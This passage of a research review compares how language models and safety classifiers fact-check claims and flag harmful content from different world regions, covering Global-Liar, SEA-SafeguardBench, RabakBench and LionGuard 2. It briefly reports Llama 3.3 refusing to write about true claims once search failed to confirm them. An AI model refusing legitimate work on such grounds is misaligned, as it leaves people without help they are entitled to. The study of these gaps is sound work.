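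Question writers chose Wikipedia tables on popular subjects in eight categories, including sports, films and politics, but didn't have to find equivalent tables for each country. Every model Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared by subject did best on travel and worst on lifestyle. Every model also did better on facts that never change than on questions about particular years. If the Brazilian questions contained more travel or fewer recent events than the Egyptian ones, the models would score higher on Brazil even if they did equally well on comparable questions about both countries.

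Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also warn that people often document facts about non-English-speaking countries in local languages, so the gaps partly reflect what is available in English. Each correct answer comes from a single Wikipedia table, and a model loses points for naming a valid item that the table leaves out. If tables about African subjects are less complete, the African scores are too low.

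One of their experiments could help separate missing knowledge from question difficulty. They gave nine models the Wikipedia page containing the answer, which raised scores by 34 to 65 points, but they do not report these scores by region. If the models still did worse on African questions when given the page, the questions themselves would be harder, and if the gap closed, missing knowledge would be the better explanation.

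### What a fair comparison must hold constant

Researchers should ask models the same questions about each country, as in WorldBench, or matched ones, as in NaijaFacts. If an indicator has data for only some of the countries, researchers can compare only those countries on that indicator. They can then average the gaps across indicators instead of pooling all the answers, so that a country doesn't score higher just because more of its questions are easy.

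The chance of a lucky guess also has to be similar across regions. Researchers can measure it with a program that gives the same answer for every country, such as zero AI bills or the world's median number of patents. If that program also scores higher on Africa than on Europe, the difference comes from the questions. A model's lead over the program in each region is then better evidence of knowledge than its raw score.

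The scoring rule should suit the quantity being measured, and a result is more convincing if it holds under a different rule. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, for instance, had models estimate the same thing in every country and measured absolute rather than proportional errors, and it too found larger errors in poorer countries. Studies should report refusals separately so that readers can see whether a country's score depends on how refusals are treated. The facts compared should also have matching dates.

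Researchers who want to measure how large the gap is should not hold web coverage constant, because uneven coverage is its likely cause. A test limited to facts that appear equally often in web text for each country would remove the gap along with that cause. It would instead show whether models handle equally well-documented facts equally well.

Matched questions may also differ from the claims a monitor receives in practice. A monitor in Kenya is more likely to receive claims about county governors than about AI patents, and it may be hard to define the British equivalent of a county governor. For estimating how many mistakes the monitor would make in Kenya, a sample of real Kenyan posts is better than a matched test, which is better suited to comparing a model's knowledge of two countries.

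## Fact-checking claims from six world regions

WorldBench and NaijaFacts asked models to supply facts, but a fact-checking monitor has to judge claims. Judging can be easier, because a model may reject a rumour about a minister it has never heard of if the story resembles other hoaxes. It can also be harder, because a model that knows a country well may not know whether last week's rumour about it is true. Two studies led by New York University researchers tested models on claims from six world regions.

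### Global-Liar

*Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) uses 600 short claims, 100 each from Africa, Asia-Pacific, Europe, Latin America, the Middle East and North America. For each region, half are true claims from leading newspapers there, and half are false claims from the fact-checking service of AFP, a French news agency. The researchers picked claims that a reader could judge without a picture or video. All the claims are in English, so language can't explain much of the difference between regions, although a fluent speaker translated nearly half of the false Latin American claims from Portuguese or Spanish.

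The models were five versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, whose training text ended in September 2021. Half of the claims date from before that month and half from after it. Each model had to answer "true", "false" or "unclear", and "unclear" counted as wrong.

On the older claims, accuracy averaged 79% for the Global North and 65% for the Global South. Mirza and colleagues put North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific in the North and the other three regions in the South. The best model, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, scored 96% on North America and 64% on Africa. The June version was more cautious and labeled 42 true claims "unclear", up from 9. Its accuracy was 8 points lower on North America and 16 points lower on Africa. These drops amount to only four and eight claims, since each region had 50 older claims, but they illustrate how an update that makes a model more cautious can lower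 accuracy more for one region than another.

A claim's date mattered more than its region. In a regression on all 600 claims, the odds of a correct answer were 50% lower for claims from after the training text ended and a little over a third lower for claims from the Global South. The researchers asked each question five times and counted every repeat as separate evidence, so these estimates are less certain than the paper's statistics suggest.

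### Three ways to check the same claims

The follow-up, *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025), used the newer models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers replaced 48 claims whose source articles had disappeared or were too short. All three models' training text extended past the date of the newest claim, so a claim's recency should have mattered much less.

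Each model judged every claim under three conditions: seeing only the claim, working as an agent that could open Wikipedia pages in up to 15 steps, and seeing the news article or fact-check the claim came from. The table shows accuracy in the first two conditions, again with "unclear" counted as wrong.

| Region | GPT-4o, claim alone | Claude, claim alone | Llama, claim alone | GPT-4o, Wikipedia | Claude, Wikipedia | Llama, Wikipedia |
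|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 43% | 66% | 67% | 19% | 24% | 58% |
| Latin America | 60% | 82% | 83% | 25% | 40% | 82% |
| Middle East | 63% | 85% | 76% | 26% | 38% | 76% |
| Asia-Pacific | 73% | 87% | 84% | 42% | 46% | 85% |
| Europe | 76% | 92% | 87% | 33% | 69% | 87% |
| North America | 75% | 97% | 96% | 52% | 74% | 93% |
| Global South | 55% | 78% | 75% | 23% | 34% | 72% |
| Global North | 75% | 92% | 89% | 42% | 63% | 88% |

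With the correct article, every model scored between 97% and 100% in every region.

When given only the claim, all three models did worst on claims from Africa, scoring about 30 points lower than on claims from North America. Each regional score has a margin of error of up to ten points, so a small difference like the one between Europe and Asia-Pacific could be chance, but a 30-point gap is far too large for that.

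Coelho and colleagues report that accuracy was on average 29.5% higher for the Global North. That figure is the mean of nine ratios, one for each model in each condition, and the two largest come from the Wikipedia condition. The average gap is 13 percentage points.

### Unclear verdicts and wrong ones

A monitor that answers "unclear" is abstaining, and a person can then take over the case. A wrong verdict does more damage. Accepting a false claim is a miss, and rejecting a true one is a false alarm. These are the verdicts on all 600 claims:

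| Condition | Model | Correct | Unclear | False claim accepted | True claim rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | GPT-4o | 390 | 184 | 21 | 5 |
| Claim alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 509 | 49 | 36 | 6 |
| Claim alone | Llama 3.3 | 493 | 7 | 89 | 11 |
| Wikipedia | GPT-4o | 197 | 396 | 4 | 3 |
| Wikipedia | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 291 | 285 | 17 | 7 |
| Wikipedia | Llama 3.3 | 481 | 24 | 69 | 26 |
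| Correct article | GPT-4o | 592 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Correct article | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 592 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct article | Llama 3.3 | 594 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Access to Wikipedia mainly changed how often the models gave a verdict. GPT-4o's verdicts were right 97% of the time with Wikipedia and 94% without it. Claude's were right 92% of the time in both conditions, and Llama's 83%. Coelho and colleagues describe GPT-4o with Wikipedia as worse than random guessing because it judged only 33% of the claims correctly. However, it gave no verdict on most of the others, and only seven of its verdicts were wrong, compared with about 300 expected from random guessing.

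The study gives the number of "unclear" answers only for all regions together, but the totals allow us to calculate limits for each region. GPT-4o with Wikipedia failed on 81 of the 100 African claims. Since it gave only seven wrong verdicts worldwide, it must have answered "unclear" to at least 74 of them. It answered "unclear" to at most 48 North American claims. By the same reasoning, Claude with Wikipedia answered "unclear" to at least 52 African claims and at most 26 North American ones.

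Llama 3.3 rarely abstained, so most of its failures were wrong verdicts. Given the claim alone, it failed on 33 African claims. Across all regions, it answered "unclear" seven times and rejected 11 true claims. Even if all 18 of those failures were on African claims, it must have accepted at least 15 of the 50 false African claims, a miss rate of at least 30%. It failed on only four North American claims, so its miss rate there was at most 8%. These results show a regional gap in misses on a fact-checking task, so the gap doesn't have to be inferred from tests of factual recall.

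Monitors built on these models would therefore fail African users in different ways. A Llama 3.3 monitor would miss more false claims, while a GPT-4o monitor would escalate most African claims, which is safer if the platform employs enough people who know the countries concerned.

### Why Wikipedia did not close the gap

Wikipedia access clearly widened the gap between North and South for only one of the three models, Claude, whose gap grew from 14 to 29 points. Llama's gap grew from 14 to 16, mostly because it got nine fewer African claims right. GPT-4o's gap stayed at 19. GPT-4o lost more accuracy on European claims than on those from any other region, but its number of correct answers fell by a larger proportion in the South, where it had fewer to begin with.

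The agent's tools were also limited. It could open a page by name, but for a long page it received only a list of section headings and had to pick one. It could not search Wikipedia's text for a phrase. One false claim was that Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, and Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, supported independence for Biafra in south-eastern Nigeria. The Llama agent opened the foreign policy sections on both men, but the parts it received covered trade, Hong Kong, surveillance and Guantánamo Bay and did not mention Biafra.

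This is a general problem with checking rumours in an encyclopedia, which seldom lists what politicians did not do. If a page doesn't mention an endorsement, the endorsement may be invented or real but too minor to include, so a careful model will answer "unclear". Many true news items are also too minor for Wikipedia. GPT-4o called 75 of the 300 true claims "unclear" when it saw only the claim and 213 when it could consult Wikipedia.

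None of this explains why some regions lost more than others. Coelho and colleagues suggest that a general source covers regional detail poorly. Most of the Wikipedia tables that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran collected for ListQA were about the United States, which fits this explanation, but the two researchers had deliberately looked for popular subjects. The models' own knowledge may matter too. A model with fairly high confidence in a verdict can keep it when a search finds nothing useful, while a model with low confidence may switch to "unclear". The gap between regions would then widen even if Wikipedia covered them all equally poorly.

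Claude's results fit either explanation. It lost 23 points in both Europe and North America, and 41 to 47 points in the other four regions. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by reading the pages the agent opened and recording how often those pages contained evidence about the claim in each region.

### What the correct article provided

The articles raised accuracy to almost 99% because they contained the answers. The model received AFP's own fact-check for each false claim and, for each true claim, the news story the researchers had taken it from. The prompt had room for only 2,000 characters, but the claims came from the top half of the articles, often from the headline. The model mostly had to find a verdict or match a sentence, which is much easier than weighing evidence.

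The result still helps explain the regional gap. If claims from Africa had simply been vaguer or harder to understand, the models should have kept making mistakes about them when given the article. They made almost none, so the problem was that they lacked information about the claims. Similarly, the gap between income groups nearly disappeared for the one WorldBench model tested with retrieval.

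In practice, a monitor would have to find the article on its own, which is possible only if someone has written one. Coelho and colleagues acknowledge that their condition leaves out claims no one has reported on yet, which are often the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

### How far to trust the regional comparison

Asia-Pacific fits awkwardly in the Global North because it contains poor countries as well as Australia and Japan. Moving it to the South makes little difference when the models are given only the claim, with a gap of 14 to 16 points for all three. In the Wikipedia condition, Claude's gap grows to about 35 points, GPT-4o's shrinks to 15, and Llama's is also about 15. The gap in unaided checking therefore doesn't depend on which group includes Asia-Pacific. The evidence that Wikipedia widens the gap comes almost entirely from Claude.

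The regional labels are also imprecise. The researchers filed the Biafra rumour under Europe, presumably because of Boris Johnson, although a Nigerian would be better placed to judge it. Such labels probably make the measured gap smaller than the real one, because they mix African subjects into the European set.

A more serious weakness is that the true and false claims come from different kinds of sources. A newspaper sentence may sound like news and a claim that AFP chose to check may sound like a rumour, so a model could score well by recognising the style without knowing whether the claim is true. AFP may also choose different kinds of claims in different regions. If its North American fact-checks cover famous conspiracy theories and its African ones cover local politicians, the North American claims will be easier for a model trained on web text. That would partly reflect web text's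 uneven coverage of the regions, but it would also mean that the two sets are not equally difficult.

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) avoided the mismatch by taking both true and false claims from fact-checkers. It tested nine models on 5,000 claims from 174 fact-checking organisations, in 47 languages, and found larger gaps for claims from the Global South and for languages other than English. However, three of the four prompts were in the claim's own language, so the gaps combine the effects of knowledge and language. Some languages also had too few true claims, and the researchers filled the shortfall with false ones, so the proportion of true claims varies by language.

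Their results on abstention resemble those of the New York University study. GPT-4o gave a definite verdict on fewer than 40% of claims, but up to 89% of those verdicts were right. The smallest Llama-2 model gave definite verdicts on up to 88% of claims, and only about 60% of those were right. Qazi and colleagues point out that organisations with little money tend to use small models, so some of the fact-checkers who most need a cautious model may end up using an overconfident one.

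### Newer tests with web search

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 are obsolete, and a current chatbot can search the whole web instead of guessing the headings of Wikipedia pages. The closest 2026 successors to the six-region test either use old models or cover a single country.

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, gathered 440 false and about 400 true claims from the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and the Arab countries, and translated each into eight languages. A model turned each claim into a search query, a search service returned five documents, and the model decided whether they supported the claim. Accuracy was highest for claims about the United States. For claims about several other places, including Iran, Nepal and Pakistan, accuracy was often highest when the search was in the local language. Searches in Igbo consistently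 gave poor results, probably because the web contains so little Igbo.

Search also made the system too sceptical. Llama 3.3 had readily written articles on true claims when asked, but often refused once it had to find supporting documents first. Khan and colleagues attribute this to information being unevenly available across languages and regions. A monitor that behaved the same way would raise false alarms about true local news whenever the first five results failed to confirm it. The Wikipedia agents mostly answered "unclear" instead, but both kinds of mistake come from treating a failed search as informative.

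More capable models still need good evidence. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including some that reason or search the web, on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. Each model had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", which is harder than choosing between true and false. They concluded that reasoning and web search were not enough without selected evidence. These claims concern the United States, the country that web text covers best, so finding the right document is difficult even for well-covered places.

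It may well be worse there. *Using LLMs for News*, by BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues, asked three chatbots for the day's news from 18 simulated locations, and the United States featured heavily in the answers everywhere. According to an article in Lawfare, a handful of unreliable sites can have a large influence on a chatbot's answer about a little-reported subject because it has so few other sources.

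### Grok in the conflicts of 2025

Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, under any post and ask whether it is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot, between February and September 2025. Chatbots made well-documented mistakes about two conflicts in those months. One way to classify these mistakes is by the information that would have prevented them.

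During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May, Grok misidentified a video of the wrecked Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on Nur Khan, a Pakistani airbase, according to AFP's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025). Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, noticed that one plane had "Sudan" written on its tail and that all the planes were passenger aircraft. A reverse image search led to an Instagram post from 31 March whose caption named Khartoum.

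This was mainly a failure to check images, not a lack of news. BOOM, another Indian fact-checker, reported that the Indian army had said it struck Nur Khan, and that claim made the false caption more believable. Knowing more about Pakistan might have helped a little, since an airbase full of airliners should look suspicious. AFP's other example from the conflict looks similar. In that case, Grok said a burning building in Nepal was "likely" Pakistan's response to Indian strikes.

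The following month Israel and Iran went to war, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, collected about 130,000 of Grok's posts about the conflict from 12 to 15 June. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examines an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, which got more than 6.8 million views on X. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. It placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and wrote that the video showed the words "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport", though the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

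Before volunteers attached a Community Note to the post, Grok said in 31% of its replies that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Within about a minute of the note appearing, Grok began citing it, and it used the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. The note worked much like the correct article in the New York University study, except that Grok still sometimes called the footage real.

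Grok's main weakness was again in reading the image, and recent news again made its answers worse. Some replies attributed the damage to a Houthi missile that had hit the airport on 4 May. In another case, Grok accepted an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv as real because CBS News, CNN and Newsweek were reporting strikes there. The reports were accurate but unrelated to the video.

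Knowledge of a country may have mattered more when users asked whether certain X accounts belonged to the Iranian state. Grok called one of them the official account of Iran's military in one reply and denied it in another. Someone who followed Iranian politics might have known the answer, but anyone could have found it in the profile, which described the account as a "commentary account". Even this is therefore an uncertain example of missing country knowledge.

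Grok did better with a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said it could not verify the story. The rumour involved no image and no reliable report existed, so Grok was right to abstain.

These cases are poor evidence about geographic knowledge gaps. The investigators picked widely shared posts from wars that the world's press was covering hour by hour. They did not measure Grok's overall error rate or whether it was higher for some countries than others. The cases do suggest that a monitor for wartime posts needs reverse image search at least as much as facts about Iran or Pakistan.

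Grok made similar mistakes when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*, by the Iranian fact-checkers at Factnameh, describes a video of an Israeli strike in Gaza that supporters of the Iranian government passed off as damage in Israel. Grok called it recent footage from Tehran. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examines a year of replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh. It finds that Grok gave some accurate answers by relying on professional fact-checkers, but also failed to spot some manipulated material. Factnameh is the only Persian-language member of the International Fact-Checking Network, so Grok would have had few alternatives without it.

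### Chatbots against state propaganda

A test from the summer of 2026 had a more encouraging result. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false stories online. They chose 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. They put all 30 questions, in English, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

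The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it correctly and reached the right conclusion. NPR counted Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France as a failure because it repeated the false report and added only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. The chatbots also left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above those results did worse than both the chatbots and the search results.

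A year earlier, NewsGuard (2025) tested 11 chatbots on false claims and found that 60% of their answers debunked the claim and 28% repeated false information. The claims, chatbots and scoring differed between the two studies, so the rise from 60% to about 75% is only weak evidence of improvement.

The stronger result in 2026 is consistent with the evidence from the wars. NPR asked typed questions, so no chatbot had to recognise an airport from a video. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story, whereas Grok often answered within hours of a post. If the chatbots could find those fact-checks or similar reports, their task resembled the condition in which Coelho and colleagues supplied the correct article. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots had found debunkings for him that existed only in Turkish.

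Search results could also mislead the chatbots. NewsGuard found that Copilot, when asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, cited an English-language site from a network that the French government had linked to Chinese state media employees. ChatGPT, given the same question, warned that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones.

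All 15 stories were false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show whether the chatbots share the excessive scepticism that Khan and colleagues found in Llama 3.3. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that some answers scored as failures gave users helpful context and links.

The subjects were also ones that journalists in many countries follow closely, such as the war in Ukraine and the politics of Taiwan. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found in a working paper that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. A search about a rumour in a Kenyan county election might return that mix of sources, so the tools may succeed less than three-quarters of the time on such claims.

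## Safety classifiers tested on Southeast Asian content

Judging whether a text is harmful, like checking whether a claim is true, can require knowledge of local facts. In Singapore, "CECA" abbreviates the name of a trade agreement with India and is also a slur for people of Indian descent. *LionGuard* (2024) describes a classifier from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) and gives the example of a comment addressed to "you CECA dogs". GovTech's classifier labelled the comment hateful, but OpenAI's Moderation service, Google's Perspective and Meta's LlamaGuard did not.

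The rest of that comment is fairly ordinary English, so the general classifiers probably failed because they couldn't interpret one word. Another comment called Malaysian residents of Singapore "leeches". GovTech's classifier missed it, while OpenAI's and Meta's caught it. These examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how often classifiers miss local harms.

### Local harms written in English

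Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested more than 20 safety classifiers and general-purpose models on content from Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Fifty students from the region wrote, translated or labelled the items. Each item exists in English and in a local language, so the English results leave out most of the language effect that NaijaFacts separated from the knowledge effect. The English prompts come in three sets:

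- **General:** 600 prompts from three existing English safety datasets.
- **Local subjects:** 3,010 prompts by native speakers, who wrote a safe and a harmful prompt about the same festival, landmark, public figure or other local subject.
- **Taboos:** 1,505 prompts asking for content that encourages or explains things people in a country should not do. A language model wrote these from templates, and four annotators labelled each one.

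The paper reports false-alarm rates and F1 scores. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The miss rates below follow from those figures and the number of harmful prompts in each set. LlamaGuard-3, PolyGuard and LionGuard 2 were built as classifiers, while Gemma-3 is a general-purpose model that the researchers instructed to act as one.

| Classifier | General: misses | General: false alarms | Local subjects: misses | Local subjects: false alarms | Taboos: misses | Taboos: false alarms |
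|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 3% | 44% | 12% | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| PolyGuard-Ministral 8B | 8% | 33% | 17% | 1% | 18% | 24% |
| LionGuard 2 | 9% | 46% | 15% | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 21% | 12% | 40% | under 1% | 50% | 2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 46% | 5% | 62% | under 1% | 91% | under 1% |

All five classifiers missed more of the harmful prompts about local subjects than of the general ones, even though every prompt was in English. Two other systems, Google's Model Armor and LakeraGuard, both commercial services, missed slightly fewer of the local prompts than of the general ones.

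False alarms were usually more common on the general set than on prompts about local subjects, probably because the general set's safe prompts were harder. Safety datasets often include harmless requests that look dangerous, while the safe prompts about local subjects were mostly plain questions about festivals and food.

Some misses in this test may reflect the classifier's cut-off score rather than a gap in its knowledge. LlamaGuard-3 scored nearly all the harmful prompts about local subjects higher than the safe ones. Its AUPRC, a measure of ranking where 100 is perfect, was 97.3 on this set and 93.9 on the general set. It still missed 40% of the harmful local prompts because their scores fell below the usual cut-off of 0.5. Tasawong and colleagues found that a cut-off of around 0.1 gave the best F1. Lowering the cut-off would catch more local harms without adding to the model's knowledge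 of Southeast Asia, but it would also raise more false alarms on general content.

### Missing facts or different rules

Some of the misses look more like disagreements about what counts as harm than gaps in local knowledge. For example, LlamaGuard-3 marked three harmful prompts from the Thai set as safe. One asks how to scold subordinates rudely, which takes no knowledge of Thailand to understand. Another asks for a post mocking a Bangkok museum as creepy. The third asks for a post insisting that sky lanterns do not disturb flights, and knowing about the lantern festival would help in judging it.

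The classifiers also used different rules from the annotators. The annotators had to consider whether a text was appropriate under a country's traditions and regulations. The instructions for the general-purpose models listed 14 kinds of harm, from violent crime to election falsehoods, but did not mention taboos. A model that could identify an act as offensive to Buddhists might still answer "safe", because its instructions did not list such offence as a harm.

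The results by country also don't match what uneven web coverage would predict. LlamaGuard-3 missed 25% of the harmful prompts about local subjects for Myanmar, 39% for Singapore and 68% for Thailand. The other four classifiers in the table also missed far more for Thailand than for Myanmar. Myanmar is the poorest of the three countries and surely has less English text about it than Singapore. The Thai writers may have included milder harms.

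The taboo set is a better test of local knowledge, but its labels are less certain. More than half of its prompts (788 of 1,505) were labeled "sensitive", either because most annotators chose that label or because no label had a majority. The paper's main results count these prompts as safe. On that basis, the average AUPRC of the 22 models with full results falls from 87 on general prompts to 51 on taboos. Without the sensitive prompts, it falls only to 80.

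Part of that difference comes from the share of harmful items in each set, because a classifier that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to that share. The share is 58% in the general set, 22% in the full taboo set and 47% in the taboo set without the sensitive prompts. The table above excludes the sensitive prompts, so its false-alarm rates for taboos cover only prompts that the annotators considered safe.

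The remaining loss of 7 points is about as large as the average drop of 5.7 points in AUPRC from putting the general prompts into local languages. The effect of language was much larger for some systems. OpenAI's Moderation service caught 54% of the harmful general prompts in English but none in Burmese.

The researchers also checked how confident three of the models were about sensitive prompts. The models scored most of them as clearly safe or clearly harmful, so a platform that escalated only uncertain cases would rarely send these prompts to a person.

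### Singlish

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents RabakBench, a test built mainly at GovTech. It contains 1,341 texts in Singlish, an English-based creole that borrows from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil, along with translations of each into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Most of the Singlish texts are comments from Singaporean web forums, some reworked into chatbot queries. Language models wrote the other 293 in an automated search for texts that five existing classifiers would misclassify. A human reviewer removed generated texts that made no sense or did not fit local usage. Three other language models then labelled every text by majority vote.

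When a classifier misses a Singlish threat, RabakBench can't show whether it lacked information about the local reference or failed to interpret the slang, because the test has no standard English version for comparison. Its translations don't solve this problem because they add another language. Native speakers also rated the machine translations into Tamil only 2.5 out of 5 on average.

The 13 classifiers had average F1 scores from 22 to 82 across the four languages. Chua and colleagues compare these with scores on standard English benchmarks. WildGuard, for example, fell from 86 on those benchmarks to an average of 47. Most of that drop comes from the translations, since WildGuard scored 79 on Singlish but 39 on Malay and 2 on Tamil.

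The paper does not report misses and false alarms, and F1 is a poor substitute here because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe. A program that flagged everything would have perfect recall and 76.6% precision, giving an F1 of 86.8. None of the 13 classifiers averaged that high. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored highest on Singlish, at 81.7, and was the only classifier given RabakBench's own definitions of harm as its rules.

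A classifier's F1 score limits how many unsafe texts it could have missed. LlamaGuard-3 scored 54.8 on Singlish. Its recall would be 38% if it raised no false alarms and 49% if it flagged every safe text, so it missed between 51% and 62% of the unsafe texts. Some of these misses are by design, because the automated search targeted LlamaGuard-3 and four other classifiers.

Even people who know Singlish may disagree about how to label a text. According to the paper, Singaporeans recognise talk of jumping onto the tracks of the MRT, the city's metro, as a common expression of frustration, but most classifiers wrongly treat it as a serious risk of self-harm. However, the instructions for the paper's own labelling models give almost the same phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts, the milder of two self-harm levels. A classifier that flagged the phrase could therefore be raising a false alarm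 or labelling it correctly under those instructions.

Neither benchmark reports separate results for banned groups or for scams that use a national payment system. RabakBench puts all crime that doesn't fit its other categories under "illegal activities", where no classifier had an F1 above 41 on Singlish. That category mixes crimes that look much the same everywhere, such as selling drugs, with crimes that depend on local facts. Researchers could test whether classifiers recognise a scam that uses PromptPay, Thailand's payment system, by writing two English versions of the same scam, one with PromptPay and one with a well-known American payment app. They would also need legitimate payment requests for both systems to measure false alarms.

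### Training a classifier on local comments

To address this, GovTech trained a classifier on Singaporean text. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which the Singapore government uses in its own systems. The training data consists of 20,333 comments from local forums, 2,098 comments that a language model had rewritten as chatbot queries, and 3,776 texts from public English datasets. The three language models that labelled RabakBench also labelled this data.

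LionGuard 2 uses an existing OpenAI model to turn each text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A small network then uses these numbers to estimate whether the text is unsafe and which of six types of harm it contains. GovTech trained only this network, and the training takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments to the training data made the results worse.

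Training on the local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for the public English data alone and 81.5 for both. This suggests that local text matters a great deal, although the two training sets also differed in size. On Singlish in RabakBench, LionGuard 2 scored 88.1, and the best of the six outside systems it was compared with scored 69.6.

That lead probably overstates what the classifier learned about Singapore. The same three models labelled both its training data and the test, so it may have learned how those models label text as well as local facts. Its score is also barely above the 86.8 it would get by flagging everything, and is consistent with any false-alarm rate from 0% to 88%. Tan and colleagues also had native speakers write 391 difficult cases, on which LionGuard 2 led its nearest competitor by 2.4 points in Chinese and 8.3 in Malay.

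SEA-SafeguardBench offers a more independent check. On its English prompts about Singaporean subjects, LionGuard 2 missed 17% of the harmful ones and LlamaGuard-3 missed 39%, while Gemma-3 27B missed 10% and raised fewer false alarms than LionGuard 2. On the 42 harmful prompts about Singaporean taboos, LionGuard 2 caught 25, LlamaGuard-3 caught 16 and Gemma-3 caught 35. The prompts are in standard English, not the Singlish that LionGuard 2 was built to handle. Local training seems to have made a small classifier useful in Singapore, but a larger general-purpose model did better on standard English without that training.

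*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as SEA-SafeguardBench, used language models to write prompts and responses for particular countries, topics and invented local people. A model then judged each text ten times to produce a label. This gave 870,000 examples per language, far more than GovTech had collected. Native speakers checked a sample and found that about 8% were both poorly written and poorly labelled.

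The largest SEA-Guard classifier, with 12 billion weights, averaged an AUPRC of 79.5 on SEA-SafeguardBench's local and taboo prompts, compared with 75.1 for the best existing classifier of similar size. However, the earlier paper's results, averaged in the same way, give 81.5 for Gemma-3 27B and 80.5 for GPT-4o, neither of which had the new training. SEA-Guard had a clearer advantage in judging chatbot responses, scoring 75.2 against 66.4 for Gemma-3 27B and 72.8 for Qwen3Guard, the best earlier classifier. The same team designed both the benchmark and the training data, so the two may share assumptions about what counts as harmful.

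### Messages without a country

Many messages don't mention where they come from. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested what models assume about such messages. The researchers gave three open models 9,261 everyday situations based on documented social norms in 75 countries. In one situation, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party. The Indonesian norm is for the host to set the present aside and open it later.

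When the question did not name a country, the models' advice matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to 7 to 9 points. The researchers also compared the numbers inside each model just before it answered, with and without the country's name in the question. Naming the United States changed them least in all three models, which suggests the models were already behaving much as if they were in the United States.

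These models were giving advice on manners, so the result is only indirect evidence about safety classifiers. If classifiers share the default, they would apply American standards to any message of unknown origin. A post that insults "the king" would look like ordinary political speech, although insulting the royal family has legal consequences in Thailand. Whether a platform should enforce such a law is a separate question, but a classifier can't apply a country's rules without knowing which country is involved.

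Tasawong and colleagues tested a simple remedy on the taboo prompts by naming the country and asking three general-purpose models to consider its culture. For prompts in English, this raised the AUPRC of SEA-LION, a model trained on much Southeast Asian text, by 3.5 points, but lowered Llama-3.3's by 0.6 points and GPT-4o's by 0.2. The researchers conclude that the instruction helps only models that already have knowledge of the culture.

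This is a weak test of the American default, because the templates for the taboo prompts already included the country's name. A better test would remove every mention of the country from the messages and compare a classifier that is told the country separately with one that isn't. It should also include the ordinary Gemma-3 27B, which scored about the same as SEA-LION without the extra instruction. Nobody tested Gemma with the instruction, so SEA-LION's gain with the instruction may not come from its regional training.

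Giving a classifier more local detail also carries a risk. When Arif and colleagues named the country but stated the opposite of its real norm, only 16% to 43% of the models' advice matched the real norm, less than when they provided no information. A post could exploit this by claiming that something offensive is normal locally. Further training on examples with false norms raised the share to between 85% and 93%, so developers may be able to reduce the problem.

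### How an average hides a weak region

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.90 on 98% of the world's harmful messages and 0.60 on the 2% that come from one region (invented figures). Its overall recall is

0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.882 + 0.012 = 0.894

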